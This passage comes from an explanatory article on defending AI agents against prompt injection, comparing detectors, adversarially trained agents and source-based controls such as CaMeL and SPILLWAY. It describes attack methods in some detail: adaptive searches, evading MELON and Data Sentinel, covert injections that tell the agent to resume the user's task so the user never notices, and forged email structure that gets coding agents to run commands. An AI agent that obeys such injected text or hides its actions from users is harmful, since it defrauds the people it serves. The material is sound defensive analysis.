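But the detector responds to all instructions, including harmless ones. Abdelnabi and colleagues consider this correct, because they think a model should never take orders from a document. For the user with a to-do list, flagging the list would be a false alarm. The detector also needs access to the model's activations, which a company that rents a model over the internet usually doesn't have. *DriftNet* (2026) cites research showing that such detectors can score almost perfectly by picking up irrelevant differences between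 the clean and attacked examples.

### Attackers who know the defence

Nasr and colleagues tested 12 defences against adaptive attackers. For most of the defences, the previously reported attack success rates were near zero, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of them.

One of their attacks is an automated search. A language model proposes a text to inject, receives the agent's response and a second model's score for the attempt, and writes an improved version. It gets up to 800 tries for each of 80 AgentDojo cases. The table shows the results for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro with no defence, with prompt sandwiching, with four classifiers (PromptGuard, Model Armor, Protect AI and PIGuard) and with MELON.

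| Defence | Tasks completed with no attack | Standard attack succeeds | Adaptive search succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% |
| Prompt sandwiching | 73% | 21% | 95% |
| PromptGuard | 72% | 26% | 94% |
| Model Armor | 59% | 28% | 90% |
| Protect AI | 39% | 15% | 90% |
| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% |
| MELON | 58% | 0% | 89% |

PIGuard resisted the search best, but the agent completed only about half as many tasks with it. This drop depends on the set-up, as He and colleagues found that PIGuard did not reduce the number of unattacked tasks Qwen3-4B completed. A score of zero on the standard attack did not reliably indicate safety. OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini also scored zero with no added defence, yet the search succeeded against it 75 per cent of the time.

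MELON depends on the attacker not knowing about the second run. On another model, Llama 3.3 70B, the search reached a 76 per cent success rate without that knowledge, by finding texts that happened to work only when the user's real request was present. An attacker who knew MELON's design told the agent to ignore the injected instruction if it was only summarising. The second run then proposed no matching call, and the success rate rose to 95 per cent.

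A defence called Data Sentinel uses a secret, much as the watermark in an industrial plant does. It prompts a model to repeat a secret key while ignoring the text under test, and flags the text as an attack if the model fails. Nasr and colleagues trained an attacker whose texts got past the detector every time. The texts let the model repeat the key but redefined its task, for example by telling it to treat a message's mood as a sign of spam.

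People were still better attackers than the search software. More than 500 people took part in a competition with $20,000 in prizes. At least one person succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that both people and the software attempted, while the software succeeded in 69 per cent of them.

These attackers had advantages that a criminal might lack. They could try hundreds of texts on the same agent, and in the search against the classifiers they also got the classifier's score after each attempt. A fraudster who sends the payment agent one email gets no such feedback, though they could practise on a copy of any publicly available detector. Defences can also increase the number of tries an attack needs. When the search succeeded against Gemini, it typically took 13 tries with no defence and 46 with PIGuard.

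### Training attackers and defenders together

One remedy for a defence that fails because it has only seen old attacks is to change the attacks during training. In Yang and colleagues' method, CoDeL, an automated attacker searches for texts that still fool the agent, favouring those that take effect several steps after the agent reads them. The agent trains on these failures, and the two stages then repeat. The agent gains 2 points for recognising and refusing an attack and loses 8 if the attack succeeds. Separately, it gains 1.2 for advancing the user's task and loses 2.5 for wasting a step, so it can't get the best score by refusing to do anything. Across three benchmarks, the attack success rate fell from 36 to 4 per cent.

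In *CoER*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) train an attacker that can inject several texts during one task and revise each after seeing how the agent responded to the last. The attacker and the agent also train against earlier versions of each other, so that the agent doesn't forget how to handle old attacks. The agent also learns from examples in which stronger models completed their tasks safely under attack.

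For a nine-billion-parameter model, attack success fell from 41.3 to 0.2 per cent, and the share of attacked tasks that the agent completed safely rose from 40 to 76 per cent. Most of the improvement came from the final stage, since training the attacker and agent together had lowered attack success only to 26 per cent. The attacker in this test could revise its texts during a task but did not train further against the finished agent. In the network-security experiments, each update restored accuracy only until the attacker could learn again, and the same could happen here.

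### When a larger collection of attacks trains a weaker agent

In November 2026, He and colleagues reported that a larger collection of attacks can produce a weaker defence. They used two automated tools, RL-Hammer and PISmith, to attack Qwen3-4B in 560 practice tasks. RL-Hammer succeeded in 33 per cent of the tasks and collected 4,282 attack texts that worked. PISmith succeeded in 69 per cent and collected 7,132.

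The team then used reinforcement learning to train one copy of the model on each collection, and tested both copies with three new attacks. The most successful attack worked in 19 of 40 cases against the copy trained on PISmith's larger collection, and in 11 of 40 against the other. PISmith's collection also produced the weaker defence in two of the three other combinations of model and training method. Forty cases is a small sample, and Zorz notes in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) that the team chose cases in which simple attacks had already beaten the unprotected model. The test compared two trained copies, so it doesn't show that training on attacks is worse than no training.

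He and colleagues think the likely cause is repetition. Once a tool finds a trick that works, such as claiming that the user's task is already finished, reusing it brings more reward than looking for another. Both tools have features meant to encourage variety, but superficial changes of wording can satisfy them.

Their own tool, PIPETTE, rewards new strategies. A language model describes how each successful text redirects the agent, leaving out details such as account numbers. The tool builds a dictionary of recurring strategies from these descriptions and gives extra reward to successful attacks that the dictionary explains poorly. On Qwen3-4B, it collected 8,299 texts, more than either of the others, and with the same reinforcement learning, the most effective new attack succeeded in only 8 of 40 cases. A large collection is therefore not a disadvantage if its attacks are varied.

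The complete method also trains the agent to look for instructions in the latest document before it acts, then check whether each planned tool call serves the user's request. Task Shield makes a similar check of tool calls from outside the model. The table shows how often an adaptive search succeeded, with up to 248 tries in each of the same 40 cases. The earlier defences are Meta-SecAlign for Llama and SecOPD for Qwen, which also work by training the model.

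| Model | No added defence | Earlier defence | PIPETTE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17.5% | 12.5% | 2.5% |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 70% | 30% | 5% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 92.5% | – | 10% |

GPT-OSS had the highest rate even though OpenAI had already trained it to rank instructions by their source. The rates also depend heavily on the attacker. Against Meta-SecAlign, 12.5 per cent of attacks succeeded in these tests, compared with 96 per cent in Nasr and colleagues' tests, where the defence protected a larger model and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the attacks. The attacker used by He and colleagues was a model with only four billion parameters and was not told how PIPETTE works. A stronger attacker with that knowledge might well do better.

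### Attacks that the user never sees

When a detector misses an injected instruction, the agent's final answer may not reveal the attack to the user. *Will the User Ever Know?* (Lee, Kim and Lee, 2026) divides successful attacks into overt ones, which the answer reveals, and covert ones, which it doesn't. For example, suppose a user asks what they spent in March, and a transaction record contains an injected instruction to change the user's password. If the agent changes the password and reports only the total for March, the attack is covert.

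In a study of 2,087 successful attacks, whether the agent's answer revealed the attack depended largely on what the agent did after carrying out the attacker's instruction. In 71 per cent of the overt cases, the agent stopped there, and its answer tended to report what it had just done. In 68 per cent of the covert cases, it returned to the user's task before answering, so the answer was about that task. An attacker can exploit this by telling the agent to resume the user's task afterwards. On four models, an attack designed to do this raised the covert success rate by between 4 and 12 percentage points over the best earlier attack.

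A company should check the record of the agent's tool calls as well as its answers. Otherwise it may mistake a covert attack for a normal task and later train the agent on that record.

### How often the alarm would be real

None of these benchmarks measures how common injections are in ordinary traffic, because the researchers chose how many attacks to include. An owner needs that figure to interpret an alarm, just as Axelsson's operators needed to know how rare break-ins were. If one task in 1,000 contained an injection and the false alarm rate stayed at 9 per cent, MELON would raise about 93 false alarms for every real attack.

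The owner can estimate how often injections occur by having staff read a random sample of what the agent reads. If they checked 3,000 documents and found no injections, the rate would probably be below 1 in 1,000, since at that rate a sample of this size would contain none only 5 per cent of the time. The staff would have to compare requests with the company's own records, because some injections look exactly like legitimate requests. The estimate would go out of date if attackers began to target the company.

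## Limiting what an input can do by its source

An injected instruction can match an honest request word for word, so a detector that checks only the wording will sometimes fail. The agent's owner can instead decide in advance what each source may make the agent do. This relies on an input's provenance, the record of where it came from and how far the owner trusts that source. In the earlier example, two invoices carried identical notes asking for payment confirmation to be sent to an outside address. Under a rule that invoices can't determine who receives the manufacturer's emails, the agent would send neither confirmation and would not need to know which note came from a fraudster.

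### Rules that developers teach the model

A model can be trained to follow such a rule. In 2024, Eric Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI proposed the instruction hierarchy, a ranking of sources that a model learns to respect when instructions conflict. OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how it wants its models to behave, has a similar ranking called the chain of command. Every policy and instruction has an authority level, which determines which of them applies. In *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz lists the levels in an earlier version, from highest authority to lowest, as platform, developer, user, guideline and untrusted text. The platform is OpenAI itself, guidelines are defaults that users and developers can override, and untrusted text includes web pages the model is reading.

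OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values in October 2026 (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the new version updates the chain of command and explains how conversations, memories and other context should inform the model's view of what people want. Mowshowitz compared the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) and judged them similar in philosophy and practice. If so, an email can still be evidence of what the user wants, but any instructions in it have no authority over the model.

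Anthropic calls the parties its model Claude works for "principals": Anthropic, the operators who build products on Claude, and the end users. A supplier who emails the payment agent is not a principal. *Claude's Constitution* (Anthropic, 2026) relies more on judgement than on a strict ranking, and mostly describes factors for Claude to weigh.

This kind of training only makes a model less likely to follow instructions in a document, as the successful attacks on GPT-OSS showed. Some researchers therefore use ordinary software outside the model to limit what an input can do based on its source.

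### CaMeL: a plan made before the agent reads anything

The best-known design of this kind is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced in 2025. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. Suppose a user tells the manufacturer's agent to find the auditor's address in this morning's messages and email her the June accounts.

1. A "privileged" language model receives the user's request and nothing else. It writes a short program that fetches the messages, gets the auditor's address from them and sends the accounts to that address.
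2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It fetches the messages but does not show them to the privileged model.
3. A "quarantined" model, which has no tools, reads the messages and returns an email address.
4. The interpreter stores the address with labels that record where it came from and who may read it.
5. Before the interpreter sends the email, a policy checks the call and the labels on its contents, then allows or refuses it. For example, the owner's policy might refuse to send accounts to any address that came from a message.

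If one of the messages contains an instruction to send the supplier list to a stranger, the quarantined model may try to obey it. But the program has no step that sends the list, and the quarantined model can't add one, so the most it can do is return the wrong address.

That could still be enough to send the June accounts to a thief. Separating the two models, which the programmer Simon Willison proposed in 2023, protects the sequence of actions but not the data that passes through them, so CaMeL adds the labels and policies to protect the data. The owner has to write policies strict enough to stop the theft, but the policy in this example would also block sending the accounts to the real auditor.

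Planning in advance has other drawbacks. An ordinary agent can look at a tool's output and work out its format, but CaMeL's planner has to know the format beforehand. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) therefore had to add an output description to every tool, which it treats as a modest, one-time job. *ToolFence* (2026) reports that CaMeL is much slower than simple filters because it may have to rewrite its program after errors and call the quarantined model many times.

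Plans are also much longer when the agent operates a computer through its screen. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), such plans averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about five and four for tasks in the AgentDojo benchmark. About 24 of the 40 branches depended on a language model's judgement. False information on the screen could therefore send the agent down the wrong branch, even though that branch was part of the original plan.

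CaMeL has a strict mode that covers some of these cases. Suppose the user says, "If the auditor is still waiting for the accounts, send them to the address on file." The address is trustworthy, but the decision to send depends on a message. Strict mode labels the results of such decisions as well as the data. Choi, Kim and colleagues tested strict mode on AgentDojo with GPT-5.2 in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026). The agent completed 86.5 per cent of tasks with no added defence and 36.5 per cent with strict mode. Their version also restricted what could reach the agent's final answer to the user, which may have contributed to the drop.

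### Two less rigid designs

FIDES, which Costa, Köpf and colleagues describe in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), lets the agent choose one action at a time, without a complete plan in advance. The system labels each piece of data by how trustworthy it is and who may see it. If the agent reads an untrusted email, its later decisions also count as untrusted, and a policy can block them from triggering a payment. The agent can avoid this by storing the email in a variable and passing it on without reading it. FIDES is more flexible than CaMeL because the agent can change course after a trusted result. Both have trouble when the right action depends on what an untrusted email contains.

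Meta's "Agents Rule of Two" (2025) is a rule for designers, not a piece of software. It recommends that, within one session, an agent without human supervision should have at most two of three properties:

- It processes untrusted input.
- It has access to private data or sensitive systems.
- It can change things or communicate with the outside world.

The payment agent has all three properties, because it reads suppliers' emails, sees the company's accounts and sends money. Under the rule, a person should supervise it, or the owner should remove one property, perhaps by letting it only draft payments. The rule is easy to apply before anyone writes a policy, but an agent with only two of the properties can still do harm. For example, an agent with no private data could read a false price on one website and publish it on another.

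### SPILLWAY: checking where an action goes

*SPILLWAY* (Lim, Chang and Lee, November 2026) proposes a narrower check, mainly on the destination of an action, such as who will receive an email or which account will receive a payment.

Tools already return many destinations, such as an email's sender, in fields separate from free text such as the email's body. SPILLWAY records the addresses and names in these separate fields before the data becomes text for the model. It allows an action if the user named the destination, or if the destination was recorded and does not also appear in free text. The agent can therefore reply to an email's sender, but it normally can't send anything to an address that appears only in the body.

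This check alone would refuse some legitimate work, so SPILLWAY adds a filter and a judge. The filter removes text that matches fixed patterns for injected instructions before the model reads it. The judge, a second language model, can then restore a refused action if it seems to follow from the user's request, unless the destination was in the text the filter removed. Without the filter, the judge approved a transfer to an attacker's account when the user had asked the agent to pay a bill.

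Lim and colleagues tested SPILLWAY with three models on AgentDojo's four groups of tasks. The table gives the averages, with two other defences, MELON and ROPE, for comparison. MELON is the detector that runs the agent a second time. In ROPE, a model reads the user's request and decides which sources the task may use, and a fixed check enforces that decision.

| Defence | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack | Attacks that succeed |
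|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.0% | 41.7% | 30.5% |
| SPILLWAY | 52.2% | 47.4% | 0% |
| MELON | 52.6% | 31.4% | 9.4% |
| ROPE | 39.5% | 34.5% | 0.5% |

ROPE does better when a stronger model chooses the sources. With GPT-4o mini as the agent and Claude Opus 4.8 choosing the sources, ROPE completed 53 per cent of tasks under attack, compared with 61 per cent for SPILLWAY.

SPILLWAY reduced the share of unattacked tasks completed only slightly on average, but in workplace chat the share fell from 68 to 57 per cent. One of its rules forbids the agent to invite a new member whose name appears only in something the agent has read, and the judge can't overrule that rule. These results can't be compared directly with those for CaMeL's strict mode, because Choi and colleagues used a much stronger model and restricted more than destinations.

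None of 2,847 attacks on SPILLWAY using one standard template succeeded, which puts the true success rate for this kind of attack below about 0.1 per cent. When Lim and colleagues replayed texts from an attacker trained by reinforcement learning, 0.6 per cent succeeded. In a set of banking attacks tuned against a different defence, 1.4 per cent succeeded. None of these attackers had adapted to SPILLWAY itself, and earlier defences often failed against attackers who had adapted to them.

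SPILLWAY has one advantage over a classifier, because rewording an email does not move the attacker's address from the body into a trusted field. But an attacker who sends the email puts their own address in the sender field. In a small test of this case, only one attack succeeded against the undefended agent. The destination check alone stopped that attack, because the attacker had also written the address in the body. With the filter on, the agent never tried to send the email. An attacker who wrote only "reply to me" might get past the destination check. The check also doesn't stop the agent from sending false information to the right person.

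### False data needs no instruction

An agent that refuses to follow any instructions in an invoice still has to use the facts in it. *SPA* (2026) points out that an attack can succeed without any malicious instruction. The agent may follow the user's plan exactly and pay the supplier's bill, but use an account number that came from the attacker.

Choi and colleagues studied a form of this attack, called agent data injection, in which the false data also appears to come from a trusted source. A language model usually receives an email as text, with punctuation marking where the sender's name ends and the body begins. The attacker writes a body that seems to end early, followed by what looks like a second email from someone the user trusts. The model may read this as two separate emails, even though the email program treats all of it as the body of one.

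The attacker's imitation of the markers doesn't have to be exact. The attack succeeded against GPT-5.2 42 per cent of the time when the software had marked the attacker's quotation marks as ordinary characters, and 39 per cent of the time when the attacker used dollar signs instead. A conventional program would reject both as markers, but a language model infers the structure even when the markers are inexact.

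The team also attacked three coding agents: Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI. In one attack, a stranger's comment on a software project appeared to come from the project's maintainer, and the agents ran the command it recommended. In another, the description of a proposed code change contained a fake record of the agent fetching the new code and finding it harmless. The agents then accepted the real code, which was malicious, without looking at it.

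On AgentDojo, existing instruction attacks succeeded 0.2 per cent of the time against GPT-5.2 with no added defence, while data injection succeeded 49.1 per cent of the time. The instruction attacks were fixed texts, so an adaptive attacker would probably do better. The gap still shows that the model's resistance to injected instructions did not extend to forged data. A classifier designed to catch injected instructions missed all 108 data attacks.

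| Defence | Tasks completed, no attack | Data attacks that succeed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.5% | 49.1% |
| Random characters in field names | 83.3% | 28.7% |
| Progent | 81.4% | 22.2% |
| CaMeL, strict mode | 36.5% | 0% |

Adding random characters to field names stops an attacker who can't guess them from imitating a field such as the sender's name. This doesn't help when the agent processes a whole list, for example by adding up every transaction, because the model may include a fake entry even if its field names are wrong. Progent uses a model to write rules about what each tool may do, and fails when the rules don't cover the detail the attacker changed.

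CaMeL needs its labels as well as its two models to stop these attacks. Without the labels, the quarantined model misread the forged data and 25 per cent of attacks succeeded. In CaMeL's normal mode, 23 per cent succeeded because a bug removed the labels from values the quarantined model had extracted. To prevent this kind of error, Nikolaou and colleagues give each new value the label of the least trusted data used to produce it.

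SPILLWAY should resist the forged second email if the attacker wants to change a destination, because it reads the sender's address before the model sees any text. The fake code review would be harder to stop because the user has already named the code change, so the agent is acting on the right object for a false reason.

A correct label also does not make a statement true. If a fraudster breaks into the bearings supplier's mailbox and sends the notice of new bank details from there, the label will show that the notice came from the supplier's address. The label can limit what the notice may do, but the agent still has to find out whether the account belongs to the supplier.

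SPILLWAY avoids this question with a fixed filter rule, which removes any claim that a payee's account has changed, along with the new account number. The rule would stop the forged notice, but it would also delete a genuine one, and the agent would keep paying an account the supplier might have closed. The rule matched nothing in AgentDojo's ordinary data, so the benchmark scores do not reflect the harm from deleting genuine notices.

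### Confirming through a channel the sender does not control

The owner can instead let an email start a check but not complete it. When the notice arrives, the payment agent marks the new account as unconfirmed and arranges a call to the supplier on a number already on file before the email came. Replying to the email or calling a number in it would not count, because whoever sent the notice could answer. The supplier has to give the account number during the call, since confirming only that it has changed banks would not show that this account is the right one.

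This procedure gives honest and dishonest senders the same power, and the call is cheap compared with the possible loss. It also suits the kind of rule that CaMeLoT, the extension of CaMeL by Nikolaou and colleagues, can check. One of their examples prevents an agent from disconnecting a computer until another step has confirmed which computer it is. A similar rule for the payment agent would be

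Always(an account number came from an email ⇒ no payment to it until a call confirms it)

CaMeL's ordinary policies check each tool call when the program reaches it. CaMeLoT checks every path through the program before execution starts, so it can reject a plan if any path omits a required phone call. It then sends the planner a description of the problem, and the planner can add the missing step.

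The network-management tests by Shayoni and colleagues show that checking an independent record can work well. A gate ignored any approval claimed in a ticket or message and looked up each change in a separate approval record, which had to match the tool, the device, the exact change and the permitted time. None of 240 attacks led to an unsafe action, and the gate allowed every change with a genuine approval. A simpler rule that banned all configuration changes blocked every genuinely approved change and still let 5 per cent of attacks through, because some attacks targeted other kinds of action.

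The gate's perfect score follows largely from the assumption that attackers can't alter the approval record. The phone call similarly relies on attackers being unable to change the supplier's number on record. An owner who uses either safeguard should make the record harder to change than what it protects, for example by requiring two employees to approve a new phone number.

The agent can check the price on an invoice against its own purchase order, which the supplier can't edit. A second website helps confirm a price only if it didn't copy the price from the first. Sometimes no independent source exists, as when the agent is choosing a new supplier from reviews by the supplier's customers. The agent then has to weigh the evidence as it would for any uncertain claim, and the owner can limit the first order to an amount the company can afford to lose.

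An agent can also lose track of where a confirmation came from. If it works for a long time, it may replace its history with a summary, which the next instance relies on. *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* (Chu, 2026) found permissions that the history did not support in 0.1 per cent of one model's summaries and 1.3 per cent of another's. When Chu replaced false approvals with neutral text, unauthorised actions fell from 24 to 7 in 120 runs, but only from 17 to 11 in a later set of 48 runs. The payment agent should therefore keep its confirmed accounts in a separate record that its summaries can't alter, with the date of each call and the phone number it used.

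### Documents that have to give instructions

Source rules are most restrictive when the user wants the agent to follow instructions in a document. If the user asks the agent to do everything on a to-do list, CaMeL's planner can't write the steps because it has no access to the list.

The user can solve this by giving the list some authority. For example, the user might tell the agent to pay any bill on the list up to £200, but only to accounts already on file. SPILLWAY has fixed rules for some such cases. It can accept an email address that the agent found in a document if the user's own words match the name in the address and the domain is already known. The authority given to the list should be narrow, because anyone who can edit the list can use it. If the user says only "do whatever it says", an attacker who edits the list gets the same powers as its real author.

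When neither the rules nor the user's request settles a case, the agent can ask a person. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* recommends requiring human approval for actions such as payments, data exports and access changes. But a person who sees only the agent's account may repeat its mistake. The three coding agents in Choi and colleagues' attacks asked for approval before running a command, and showed the user reasoning based on the forged data. The researchers argue that users would probably approve. An automated checker they tested referred 14 of the 108 data attacks to a person, but gave the right reason for only one.

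People may also approve requests out of habit, just as operators stop trusting an alarm that is usually false. Suppose that each month the manufacturer makes 4,000 payments and receives eight notices of new bank details, and that one notice in 200 is forged. A clerk who has to approve every payment will see about 100,000 requests for each forgery, compared with 200 if the agent asks only about new accounts.

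Even one in 200 is rare enough for a clerk to click "approve" without thinking. To make approving by habit harder, the owner can ask the clerk to type in the account number that the supplier reads out on the phone. The software then compares it with the number in the email, without showing the clerk the emailed number. A clerk can still cheat by opening the email and copying the number, but that is no longer the easiest option.
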